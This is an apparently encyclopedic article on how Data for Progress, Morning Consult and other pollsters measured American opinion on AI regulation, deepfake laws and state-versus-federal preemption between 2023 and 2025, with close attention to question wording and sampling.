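# Data for Progress and Morning Consult polling on AI regulation, 2023 to 2025

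## The two pollsters and their first AI surveys, 2023

Data for Progress, a progressive think tank and polling firm, and Morning Consult, a commercial research company, both survey American public opinion online. In the spring of 2023 both asked Americans how far government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text and computer code on request, the previous November. Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (2023) reports that it drew more than 100 million monthly users within two months. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and legislators, technology companies and campaign groups began to argue over whether it should, citing polls.

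Most of those polls found majority support for regulation. The size of the majority and the gap between Democrats and Republicans varied considerably with the question's wording and the kind of people sampled.

### Who runs the polls and who pays

Data for Progress is open about its politics. Data for Progress' *Our Mission* offers polling, messaging and policy ideas to progressive causes, campaigns and candidates. The group's page on the donation platform ActBlue presents it as a project of Tides Advocacy, a non-profit of the type that American tax law allows to lobby. Besides taking donations, it sells polls and message tests, and Idealist's *Data for Progress*, a profile on a site for non-profit organisations, says that it "measures — and moves — public opinion". In late 2025 Data for Progress (2025) named Ryan O'Donnell, a survey methodologist who had worked with it since 2019, as its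 next executive director. A political purpose does not necessarily bias a sample. Chris Skovron of the polling company Civiqs told the Columbia Journalism Review that Data for Progress had an agenda but that its methods were sound. Civiqs had worked with the group, so Skovron was not a neutral judge, but his distinction is fair, and it suggests that the group's agenda is more likely to show in its choice of questions.

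Morning Consult is a commercial pollster, while Data for Progress polls to advance a cause. According to its *Data & Methodology*, Morning Consult collects 30,000 interviews a day across dozens of countries and sells access to the results, along with custom studies for clients. In its own tracking, Morning Consult picks the questions and decides what to publish. In a commissioned poll, an outside group pays, usually helps choose the questions, and decides which answers to publicise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2017), a business lobby, released an AI poll of this kind with Morning Consult in October 2017, years before ChatGPT. Both kinds of poll carry Morning Consult's name, so a newspaper reader can easily mistake a client's poll for the firm's own finding. The best protection is to check the topline, the published list of questions in their exact words with the results for the whole sample.

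Demand Progress, which also publishes AI polls, is a grassroots campaign group separate from Data for Progress. *Daniel Schuman* (2019), a U.S. House of Representatives biography of the group's policy director, puts its membership at 2.5 million.

### Samples, weights and the margin of error

For these polls, both firms use web panels, pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys online, rather than drawing names at random from the population. Fischer's *How We're Thinking About Polling the Midterms*, written before the 2022 elections, explains that Data for Progress buys respondents from several panel marketplaces, fills quotas so that no group runs far short, and removes or marks down people who race through the questionnaire or fail checks on attention and truthfulness. Morning Consult's *About Our Data* describes a similar method, with automated bidding for respondents from outside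 panel companies and quotas by age, gender, education and sometimes language.

Quotas leave small mismatches between the sample and the population, and weighting corrects them. In an example from Morning Consult (2024), 50 of 100 respondents are under 45, compared with 46% of the population. Each younger respondent therefore gets a weight of 0.92 and each older one a weight of 1.08. To match several characteristics at once, both firms use raking. They adjust the weights to fit the population on age, then gender, then education. Each adjustment slightly upsets the previous fit, so they repeat the steps until all the characteristics match.

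Morning Consult's general AI surveys of 2023 represent adults, while Data for Progress usually reports likely voters, which leaves out people who seldom vote. Data for Progress also includes recalled presidential vote among its weights. Morning Consult does the same for political work, though it typically leaves out party identification because that shifts from month to month. Its 2023 adult surveys were weighted only by demographics, so respondents' recalled vote could differ from the election result. In the crosstabs (tables that split results by group) of Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), 952 respondents recalled voting for Joe Biden in 2020 and 681 for Donald Trump. That is 58% for Biden among the two men's voters, compared with about 52% in the actual election. Faulty memory may explain some of the gap, since people tend to over-report having backed the winner.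 The imbalance hardly changes the total on questions where the parties nearly agree.

For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half. At that value, a sample of 2,212 has a margin of 2.1 points, which Morning Consult rounds to ±2. The 1,257 likely voters in an August 2025 survey by Data for Progress (2025) give a margin of 2.8 points, rounded to ±3. Weighting adds some uncertainty. Morning Consult reported a "design effect" of 1.38 for a September 2024 poll in Pennsylvania, which would widen a margin by about 17%.

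The margin of error formula covers only random sampling error, and it assumes a random sample. As Pew Research Center noted in work on opt-in surveys, no vendor claims that these are probability samples, and people without internet access cannot join. Researchscape, another online pollster, holds that a theoretical margin of sampling error does not apply to such samples. The margin also does not account for leading questions. It is still a useful lower limit on the error, especially when comparing parties. Morning Consult's poll of early April 2023 had 918 Democrats and 657 Republicans. With groups of that size, a gap between the parties needs to be about 5 points, or closer to 6 after weighting, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

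### "More regulated": Morning Consult, April 2023

Between 19 and 22 April 2023, Morning Consult asked 2,212 adults about the companies that make AI. The Institute for Public Relations (2023) reported that 43% thought government should make these companies "more regulated", including 49% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans. The gap between the parties is borderline statistically significant. Tech Brew's *US adults aren't sure if they trust the AI industry* reported that only 10% in the same survey wanted less regulation. Independents were probably the least likely to want more. If the parties had the same shares of the sample as two weeks earlier, the overall 43% implies that only about a third of independents chose "more".

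The parties differed more clearly on trust. Among all adults, 38% trusted AI companies to do the right thing, 36% did not, and 26% were unsure, so net trust (the share trusting minus the share distrusting) was 2 points. The companies had the trust of 47% of Democrats, 33% of independents and 32% of Republicans, an order that changed in later surveys.

The 43% figure is 28 points below a much-quoted result from Morning Consult's own 2017 polling, which found that 71% of Americans favoured national regulation of AI. *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) still cited the 2017 result in February 2023 as evidence of public support. These polls cannot show that support fell as AI became famous.

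The 2017 survey was a weekly omnibus with a block of 39 questions on AI. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* identifies it as National Tracking Poll 170401, and the registered-voter edition of Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #170401* (2017) gives the dates as 30 March to 1 April. Scherer (2017), in *Op-ed*, reported the results for 2,200 respondents: 74% of Republicans, 73% of Democrats and 62% of independents supported national regulation, and about 15% of the whole sample were unsure. Respondents in 2017 were asked whether they supported or opposed national regulation of AI, while those in 2023 were asked whether they wanted more regulation of the companies selling it, less, or neither. Answers to the 2023 question could also depend on how much regulation respondents thought already existed. Someone who believed the government already regulated AI, and was content with that,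 would be among the 71% who supported regulation in 2017 but not the 43% who wanted more in 2023.

Answer options alone can change a poll result substantially. In February 2023, the survey company YouGov asked about regulating dozens of industries, using a five-point scale. YouGov's *Regulation of Industries* (2023) shows that 33% wanted AI "much more" regulated and 25% "somewhat more", 58% in total. The share wanting less regulation was 10%, the same as in Morning Consult's April survey. YouGov surveyed adult citizens and did so earlier, but much of the 15-point difference in support for more regulation is likely due to lukewarm respondents being able to choose the mild "somewhat more" option.

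Changing a noun in a survey question may affect responses much less than changing the answer options. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, randomly assigned respondents to statements that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management. More than eight in ten agreed, and the differences between the versions were too small to distinguish from zero.

Scherer thought support for regulation in 2017 was "broad" but not deep. Only 37% strongly supported national regulation, and 48% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about AI. He guessed that people who knew the technology better would be less keen to regulate it, but he had no crosstabs to check this. Morning Consult's poll of 3 to 6 April 2023 allows a rough test, using a question about pausing the development of advanced AI. Among people who used AI at least weekly, 64% supported a pause and 28% opposed it. Among those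 who had not used it in the past month, 52% supported a pause and 18% opposed it. Weekly users were more likely to have an opinion, with 8% giving none compared with 30% of the others, but support exceeded opposition by a similar margin in both groups, 36 points among weekly users and 34 among the others.

### Describing ChatGPT first: Data for Progress, March 2023

Data for Progress surveyed voters in March 2023 and published the results on 10 May. Kacholia reports in *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI* that 55% of respondents had heard "nothing at all" about ChatGPT and 10% had heard "a lot". The share who had heard nothing was 63% among voters without a college degree and 62% among those over 65.

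Other surveys suggest that this was roughly right, perhaps a little high. Change Research (2023) found in March that 50% of voters had never heard of ChatGPT. Pew Research Center (2023), whose panel is a probability sample, found that 18% of adults had heard "a lot" that month, nearly twice the Data for Progress figure. Awareness later grew, but in February 2024 Pew Research Center (2024) found that 34% had still heard nothing at all. People's reports of their own knowledge are weak evidence in any case. In Morning Consult's early April poll, 59% claimed to have heard "a lot" or "some" about artificial general intelligence, a far more specialised idea, although 67% had not used any AI application in the past month.

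After the awareness question Data for Progress gave respondents a description of ChatGPT's features and its possible consequences for various industries. It then asked for their feelings and their views on policy. The largest group, 47%, were "concerned", 19% "indifferent" and 16% "scared". Concern was much lower among voters aged 18 to 34 (32%) than among those over 65 (55%). The policy results were these:

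| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down AI progress | 56% | 52% | 57% | 58% |
| Create a federal AI agency (net support) | +35 | +63 | – | +18 |
| Make companies release training data | 79% | 83% | 78% | 76% |
| Antitrust action against major tech companies | 66% | 64% | 66% | 67% |

Kacholia's article summarizes the questions but omits their full wording and the number of respondents, so the party differences call for some caution. If the sample was about as large as in the firm's 2025 survey, chance could explain the 6-point gap on slowing AI but not the 45-point gap on the agency.

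These results come from informed questions, which respondents answer after reading a description or arguments. Pollsters have good reason to ask them, because someone who has never heard of ChatGPT has no opinion about its training data and could only guess if asked without context. But the answers then measure a reaction to the description. The 55% who knew nothing had to rely almost entirely on what the pollster chose to mention, and a text about medical research might have produced a different result from one about lost jobs. An informed question comes closest to measuring what people might think if a campaign reached them with that message and no opponent replied. Kacholia's closing paragraph attributes the results to voters who have learned what ChatGPT does, but the title omits that condition.

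In the question on slowing AI, voters who chose to slow it down explicitly accepted a loss of short-term growth and international competitiveness. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) records that voters chose between two messages, with 56% agreeing with the one for slowing down and 35% with the one against. It also shows how much results depend on the format of the question. When Public First, another polling firm, offered "continue around the same pace" as an answer, 39% took it and only 33% wanted to slow down. When the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group in favour of caution, had YouGov present brief arguments first, 82% preferred to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% to speed up. Any of these results could be reported as the share of Americans who want slower AI. A more reliable finding than any of the majorities is that few people chose acceleration wherever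 a poll offered it as a plain option.

The Republican results are harder to explain. Republicans were at least as keen as Democrats to slow AI down, yet their net support for an agency was 45 points lower. They seem to have objected to a new federal body with its own staff and standing authority. Dislike of government action in general cannot explain the gap, because 76% of them would compel companies to publish training data and 67% backed antitrust action, a fairly drastic use of federal power. Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* reports a poll in which 72% of Americans did not trust the federal government to regulate AI and 83% did not trust the companies, including 86% of Republicans. Someone who distrusts both may well prefer less AI to a regulator for it. The idea of an agency also came from Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, and if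 the question mentioned him, the party label alone would have reduced Republican support somewhat.

Morning Consult's early April poll shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to support a pause on advanced AI (61% to 58%), but less likely to support an international agreement on the use of AI (56% to 64%). The 3-point difference means nothing by itself, but its appearance in another firm's poll, with a different sample, makes it less likely that Data for Progress's wording produced the result on slowing AI. However, before Morning Consult asked about a pause, respondents had read that "high-profile people in the tech industry, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak" wanted one, and had answered items on whether AI might become sentient or threaten human existence. This earlier material could have informed or alarmed them as much as a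 description would.

### Support without urgency: Axios and Morning Consult, October 2023

None of these surveys asked voters to weigh AI against anything else. Morning Consult did so in a poll of 2,203 adults for the news outlet Axios from 27 to 29 October 2023. Axios' *Poll* (2023) reported that regulating AI ranked 11th among 15 priorities. It was a top priority for 27%, and "important, but a lower priority" for another 33%. Avoiding a government shutdown ranked first, followed by reducing the federal deficit, reforming health care and stimulating the economy. Regulating technology companies ranked 14th.

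Among the same respondents, 78% said that makers of political advertisements should have to disclose how they used AI, and 64% wanted disclosure in professional settings. This is consistent with only 27% placing the subject near the top of the government's work, because people can support a proposal when asked about it without considering it a priority. A legislator can therefore expect few complaints for either voting for disclosure or doing nothing. Axios accordingly took the public's lack of urgency as a sign that Congress might leave the matter until after the 2024 election.

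That was a reasonable reading of the incentives, but the headline, "AI regulation is not a priority for Americans", overstated the results, since six in ten respondents called it important to some degree. Its rank also depended on the other issues listed, which included a government shutdown that Congress had only weeks to avert and a war between Israel and Hamas that had begun that month. Some respondents may have ranked it low more from doubt that AI could be regulated than from indifference, since 44% of women and 23% of men thought it was impossible.

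As with support, the measured priority varies with the question format. AI Impacts noted in September 2023 that fewer than 1% of people named AI when asked openly for the country's most important problem. When Axios listed it with 14 other issues, 27% called it a top priority. A Fox News poll of registered voters in May 2026 asked about AI regulation by itself, and 40% said it was extremely urgent for the government to act and 37% said very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Concern may have grown a lot in the two and a half years between the last two polls. But a question with no competing issues would have produced a higher figure than the list even in October 2023, and no one can tell from these polls how much of the rise from 27% to 77% is due to the format.

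## Deepfake bills and the free-speech reply, 2024 to mid-2025

In January 2024, sexually explicit deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across the social network X. Deepfakes are realistic AI-made images, video or audio of people saying or doing things they never said or did. With a presidential election due in November, legislators worried about political deception as well as sexual abuse, and wrote bills against both. A bipartisan group of senators proposed the DEFIANCE Act (Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits), which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. According to Politico Pro's *Onboarding AI into the Workplace* (2024), at least 15 state legislatures held hearings early that year on AI in campaign messages, and the Indiana House unanimously passed a disclosure bill. With these bills, pollsters could ask about particular rules instead of regulation in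 general.

### The Data for Progress surveys of early 2024

Data for Progress ran two online surveys of likely voters, one of 1,231 people from 31 January to 1 February and one of 1,225 people from 2 to 5 February. It published the later survey with Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies. Fairclough and Blank reported both surveys on 8 February in *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. *Artificial Intelligence Public Polling* (2024), a set of slides from the public affairs firm Seven Letter, gives the exact wording of several questions.

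| Proposal | Survey | In favour | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies must label content used to influence an election | 2–5 February | 83% | 10% |
| Creators must disclose that media depicting a person is fake | 31 January–1 February | at least 80% in each party group | – |
| DEFIANCE Act | 31 January–1 February | at least 85% in each party group | – |
| Assess the risks of AI in critical government sectors | 31 January–1 February | 73% | 15% |
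| Create a national AI research database | 31 January–1 February | 68% | 16% |
| Hire more AI specialists across the federal government | 31 January–1 February | 57% | 28% |

The later survey began with a one-sentence definition of deepfakes and a question about concern over their use against candidates in November. Of those surveyed, 47% were very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned, for the published total of 80%, while 15% were "only a little" concerned and 5% not at all. The total was similar among Democrats (82%) and Republicans (79%).

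Respondents chose which of two statements was closer to their view: that companies developing AI tools should have to label AI-generated content used to influence an election, or that they should not. The second statement gave no reason for leaving content unlabelled, such as expense or free speech, so people without a settled view had nothing to weigh against a rule that sounds clearly useful. Democrats (85%), independents (84%) and Republicans (81%) all wanted labels, with differences small enough to be due to chance. Morning Consult and Axios had found similar support (78%) for disclosure in political advertisements the previous October.

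The two questions about bills came from the earlier survey. Fairclough and Blank write that the state bills would require anyone who creates a fake of a person to disclose it, for example with a watermark on a video, and that the DEFIANCE Act would let people sue whoever created a nonconsensual, sexually explicit fake of them. They mention no drawbacks or opposing arguments in either case.

The last three items came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Data for Progress introduced them as actions the Biden administration had taken and asked voters whether they supported or opposed each one, again without mentioning a cost. Biden's name probably put off some Republicans, but it introduced all three items, so it cannot explain why hiring drew 16 points less support than risk assessments. More likely, some voters disliked adding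 federal staff, as many Republicans had seemed to in 2023 when asked about a new AI agency.

### What became of the DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act has not become law. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in the 2023–24 Congress, but it stalled in the House (The Washington Times, 2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had objected in June 2024 that the bill was too broad and could bring many lawsuits against platforms trying to remove deepfakes.

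The DEFIANCE Act's sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. The Senate again passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, amid an uproar over explicit AI-generated images on X, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). Data for Progress had described to voters a right to sue the creator of such an image. The version the Senate passed would also let victims sue people who knowingly share the image or who request and receive it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks where members of Congress stand. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 where the image is tied to assault, stalking or harassment, and labelling the image as fake would be no defence.

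By 2 December 2026 the House had not voted on the DEFIANCE Act. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the Democrat who leads the bill there, blamed the delay on her name being on it, DeFrank (2026) reported in *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*. In November the celebrity Paris Hilton, herself a target of such images, went to the Capitol to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The digital-rights group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House breaks in December without voting, and says only the Speaker's decision stands in the way. Congress did enact a related law, the Take It Down Act, in May 2025. It makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

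A bill can evidently remain pending for almost three years despite 85% support in every party group. This may be partly because voters ranked AI low among their priorities in late 2023.

### Support after hearing the other side

Two weeks after the Data for Progress surveys, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation ran a survey that included the arguments they had left out. For its *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 3,610 registered voters worked through a long briefing between 16 and 23 February. For each deepfake proposal they saw, respondents read arguments for and against, rated how convincing each one was, and then chose "favor" or "oppose", the only options offered. Each of the three proposals was shown to about two thirds of the sample.

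| Proposal | Found the free-expression argument convincing | In favour afterwards | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label all publicly distributed deepfakes | 53% | 83% | 16% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 45% | 84% | 16% |
| Ban sharing sexual deepfakes without consent | 41% | 86% | 14% |

The argument against labels was based partly on the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The other objections were that labels would require a new bureaucracy and lead viewers to trust any fake that lacked one. Although 53% of respondents found this argument convincing, 83% endorsed the labeling rule immediately afterward. Those shares add up to 136%, so at least 36% of respondents must have both found the argument convincing and endorsed the rule.

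The 83% matches the Data for Progress figure for labelling, although this proposal covered all public deepfakes, not just election content. Opposition was higher, at 16% compared with 10%, probably partly because this survey had no "don't know" option. Respondents had also read arguments in favour, which almost nine in ten found convincing, and before that, pages about the harms of AI. The survey therefore shows support after people have read both sides, and does not isolate the effect of the objection.

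### The FIRE poll of May 2025

Morning Consult, meanwhile, took commissions from groups with quite different aims. In October 2024 it polled for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. MacKenzie reported in *Polling Shows Most Voters Say They’ve Been Exposed to AI Misinformation* that 55% of voters said they had seen AI-generated false information during the election. That figure depends on voters' ability to recognise such material, and only 11% had told Data for Progress that they could tell AI-generated media from real media.

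From 13 to 15 May 2025 Morning Consult interviewed 2,005 registered voters for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group that lobbies against many deepfake laws. Sixty per cent thought that sharing AI-generated content did more harm to the electoral process than government regulation of it, according to FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025). Respondents then had to choose between two aims, each with a price attached:

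- protecting free speech in politics, even if that means allowing some deceptive content (47%);
- stopping deceptive content, even at the expense of limiting speech that the First Amendment would otherwise protect (37%).

The remaining 16% chose neither. The 10-point lead for free speech is too large to be chance, though 47% falls short of a majority.

FIRE also reported that 81% were concerned that rules on election-related AI content could be abused to suppress criticism of elected officials. FIRE's *Americans worry about AI in politics* reports that 45% were "extremely" or "very" concerned, and a guest essay, FIRE's *People want AI regulation*, reports that 69% were at least "moderately" concerned. The remaining 12 points must come from people who were only slightly concerned. Including slight concern in the 2024 Data for Progress results gives 95% concerned about deepfakes of candidates.

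FIRE's *Voters want AI political speech protected* (2025) reports that respondents judged two opposed statements separately. It found that 77% thought preserving free speech should be the government's main priority in AI law, and 74% thought protecting people from misinformation was more important than protecting free speech, so at least 51% must have agreed with both. These totals apparently include lukewarm agreement, because FIRE elsewhere gives 39% for the first statement and 41% for the second, but support for the two is about equal on either measure. Most voters hold both aims and have not ranked them, and the 47% to 37% result shows which way they lean when they have to choose.

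### Whether the polls conflict

Other polling makes it unlikely that the gap between 83% for labels and 37% for stopping deceptive content reflects a change of mind between February 2024 and May 2025. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* reports that 84% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats surveyed in 2025 favoured protections against deepfakes that use a person's voice and likeness without permission.

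Differences between the questions explain most of the gap. Data for Progress asked about a remedy by itself, while FIRE asked voters to rank two values. A voter can consistently want labels and put political speech first, because a label tells viewers that a video is fake without removing it. Support for a ban on campaign deepfakes is harder to reconcile with FIRE's free-speech option. But the Maryland respondents could read the objection, decide that the ban would do little damage to legitimate speech, and support the ban. FIRE's respondents could not make that judgment, because their option to stop deceptive content included a loss of protected speech.

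However, a majority can still support restrictions when a question mentions the tradeoff. The guest essay on FIRE's site cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 55% of Americans supported government restrictions on false information online even if these limited free expression. FIRE's question was specifically about political speech and named the First Amendment, which may have made the loss seem more serious. The presidency had also changed hands between the two polls, so voters would have had to trust different officials with such rules. The polls differ in too many ways to say how much each difference mattered.

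How much a deepfake law restricts speech depends on how the legislature drafts it. FIRE complained that proposals in Texas and Vermont would have covered satire, parody and memes shared by ordinary citizens. Beller (2025), in *In Support of S. 23*, recommended a Vermont bill that required deepfakes to be labelled rather than banning them. The bill applied only within 90 days of an election and only to people who knowingly shared an unlabelled deepfake, though it covered influencers and other private citizens as well as candidates. FIRE did not give the number of the Vermont bill it criticised, so it may have meant a different one. Neither the 83% nor the 47% figure measures whether voters would want to penalise someone for sharing an unlabelled joke.

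### How the groups presented the numbers

A week after Data for Progress published its results, Accountable Tech (2024) called for labels on all AI-generated content, although the poll it had co-published asked only about content used to influence an election. Later that year, Accountable Tech and its allies asked platforms to prohibit deceptive election deepfakes but allow satire that viewers would easily recognise as manipulated (*40 Civil Society Orgs Demand Big Tech Take Action to Prevent Deepfakes*, 2024). By making that exception, they acknowledged a risk to speech that the poll's labelling question had left out.

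Seven Letter reported its poll more carefully in its slides, which included the question wording and the 10% who opposed labels, than in its blog post. In the post, *A new misinformation threat is causing Americans significant concern*, George, Scott-Johnson and Beckerman (2024) wrote that 89% of voters said they could not distinguish AI-generated media from the real thing. That figure includes everyone who did not answer "yes". In the slides, 30% answered "no", 50% answered "it depends" and 9% did not know.

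Two years later, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, used the labelling result in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). The memo reports the party figures accurately, but it leaves out the question, the fact that the question stated no drawbacks, and the FIRE poll. It also opens by claiming that voters in both parties overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment, which support for labelling election content does not show.

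FIRE's press release included the 60%, below a headline about strong support for free speech. It left out the 74% who put protection from misinformation first, a figure FIRE conceded in its later essay. It also said that voters preferred free speech "regardless of political ideology", whereas a FIRE article on the same poll noted that the preference was stronger among Republicans and independents than among Democrats. That article's title said Americans were "more worried about government censorship" than about AI in politics. The article does not mention the 60%, which contradicts its title.

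In January 2026 FIRE asked about AI again, this time through the Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth College. Of 1,000 Americans, 72% were at least somewhat concerned about everyday uses of AI, and 72% about government regulation of human expression that uses it. Sean Stevens, FIRE's chief research adviser, concluded in FIRE (2026) that Americans "reject the false choice between regulating AI and protecting free speech". Eight months earlier, FIRE had asked voters to make a very similar choice and had built its campaign on their answer.

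## Whether states or Congress should regulate AI, in the polls of 2025

With no general federal law on AI, states were writing the rules on deepfakes and many other AI issues. In 2025, 38 states adopted around 100 AI measures, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats. On 22 May that year, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) summarises the debate. Supporters said that overregulation by the states could slow the United States in competing with China, and that national rules would come later. Critics, including the institute's own scholars, objected that the moratorium would void existing protections, such as a Utah law that stops mental health chatbots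 from advertising to their users.

Under the Senate's milder version, states that regulated AI would only have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision. Thom Tillis, a Republican, cast the only vote to keep it (Insurance Journal, 2025). In the autumn, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise showed interest in attaching a similar ban to the annual defence bill. Congress had still not agreed on a national standard when President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December.

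During these months Morning Consult polled for groups on both sides.

### Three Morning Consult polls

TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, commissioned a survey of registered voters in June, while the Senate was considering the moratorium, and repeated most of it in November. Its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) and *National Tracking Poll* (2025) list the questions in order. In each survey, respondents chose twice between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence". They were asked to choose "even if neither is exactly right" and had no "not sure" option.

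The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, commissioned the third poll a week after Trump signed his order. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), respondents could say that "states should have the ability to pass laws regarding AI", to address local needs and concerns, or that "states should be prohibited from passing laws on AI", to spare companies a patchwork of regulations.

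| | TechNet, 3–4 June | TechNet, 22–24 November | Tech Oversight Project, 17–19 December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered voters | 2,065 | 1,978 | 1,800 |
| Single national policy | 71%, later 76% | 71%, later 75% | – |
| Prohibit state laws | – | – | 24% |
| States make their own policies or laws | 29%, later 24% | 29%, later 25% | 57% |
| Not sure | not offered | not offered | 18% |

Only TechNet's November poll has a published party split on these questions. In that poll, 76% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats chose the national policy the second time, which implies that about 77% of independents did too. For June, TechNet said only that the parties agreed within the margin of error.

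Excluding unsure respondents to make the polls easier to compare, 1,032 of 1,471 people in December, or 70%, wanted states to be able to pass laws. In June, the states' share was 24% when the question was asked a second time. TechNet's own results were still almost the same in late November, less than four weeks before the December poll, so opinion did not swing by 46 points in six months.

### Arguments, missing options and the president's name

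In June, respondents answered nine items between the first and second times they were asked the question, and nearly all of these items contained an argument for national rules. For example, respondents read that keeping up with 50 changing sets of state laws would make it harder for smaller companies to develop AI, and that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year. They were not told how few of those bills had become law. The argument for state regulation was half a sentence, which said that "states should be empowered to lead the way". In November, each respondent answered 12 such items.

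All this moved a net of only about 4% of respondents to the national side each time. The question was first asked after questions about China and a statement in favour of a single national standard, so even the first answers were not a clean baseline. But one statement is unlikely to have produced a majority of 71%, so the arguments can explain only a small part of the gap.

The lack of a "not sure" option does not explain much more. In June, between 17% and 22% had no opinion on TechNet's agree-or-disagree statements about national standards. If a fifth of the sample also had no view on the main question, and all of them picked the national policy because they had to choose, the national policy would still have led by 51% to 29% without them.

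The Tech Oversight Project's question also had problems. It followed items on five possible harms and two possible benefits of AI, on Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, and on a White House dinner for technology leaders. It then described Trump as having signed an order that "restricts states from enacting their own laws" on AI. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states can still pass such laws but risk a lawsuit or lost funding. The order directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directs the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and make states that have them ineligible for some broadband money, as far as federal law allows. White House advisers are to draft a bill overriding state laws that conflict with the administration's policy,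 except those on child safety or a state's own use of AI. "Restricts" fairly describes this pressure, but many respondents probably pictured an outright ban.

Naming Trump could have pushed Democrats towards the states and Republicans away from them. The topline has no party breakdown to test this, but *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll by the campaign group Demand Progress, suggests the two effects would roughly cancel out. It covers 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November. One question described a bill in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, without saying who was behind it. Republicans sided with the states by 47% to 41%, and Democrats by 57% to 30%. A later question presented the ban as a Republican plan for the defence bill, with an argument from each party. Republicans favoured the plan by 44% to 32%, and Democrats opposed it by 65% to 16%. In the whole sample, the states'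 side led by 17 points on the first question and 18 on the second.

### How one voter can give both answers

Most of the gap must come from what the options meant. TechNet's respondents chose between one national policy and fifty state ones, and the question did not mention that a national policy would cancel state laws. "Development policy" is also vague. It could mean safety rules for companies that build AI models or a plan to promote the industry, and neither clearly covers a state law on deepfakes. The December question, by contrast, offered a ban on state laws without any federal rules to replace them.

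Neither question had an option for people who wanted both levels of government to act, who were probably the majority. In May, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. These voters could choose the national policy in TechNet's poll because it was the only option that promised federal action, and choose state laws in December because the alternative was to prohibit them. If the polls describe the same electorate, at least 28% of voters would give both answers, since 71% and 57% add up to 128%.

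There is some sign of this in TechNet's survey. In June, 70% agreed with a statement that national standards were vital for companies working in several states and "can still allow states to address concerns" of their residents. At least 46% of the sample must have both agreed with that statement and chosen the single national policy the second time they were asked. They agreed with something very close to the reason that the Tech Oversight Project's question gave for letting states legislate.

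In the same week as TechNet's November poll, Demand Progress offered voters an option that TechNet had left out, a minimum federal standard that states could add to. Of the 1,529 likely voters who answered, 53% chose it. Another 34% wanted a single national standard with no state additions, about half the 71% who chose a national policy in TechNet's poll. Many of that 71% apparently wanted federal rules without taking power away from the states. Republicans and Democrats had agreed in TechNet's poll, but here 46% of Republicans and only 24% of Democrats wanted the single national standard.

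The option that 53% chose included a federal standard, so opponents of preemption cannot treat the result as a vote against national rules. But it does count against the kind of preemption that Congress was considering. In another Demand Progress question, 56% wanted states to be able to add to a minimum standard if Congress passed one, and 31% were against this.

### Other polls on a ban

Several other groups asked about blocking state laws during 2025. No Data for Progress poll on the subject came to light.

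| Sponsor and date | What the question asked about | For blocking | Against | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Sense Media, May | Ten-year ban in the budget bill | – | 59% | – |
| Institute for Family Studies, June | Ten-year block by Congress | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November | Block added to a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| Demand Progress, November | Bill to stop states passing AI laws | 35% | 52% | 12% |
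| Tech Oversight Project, December | Trump's order; state laws or a ban | 24% | 57% | 18% |

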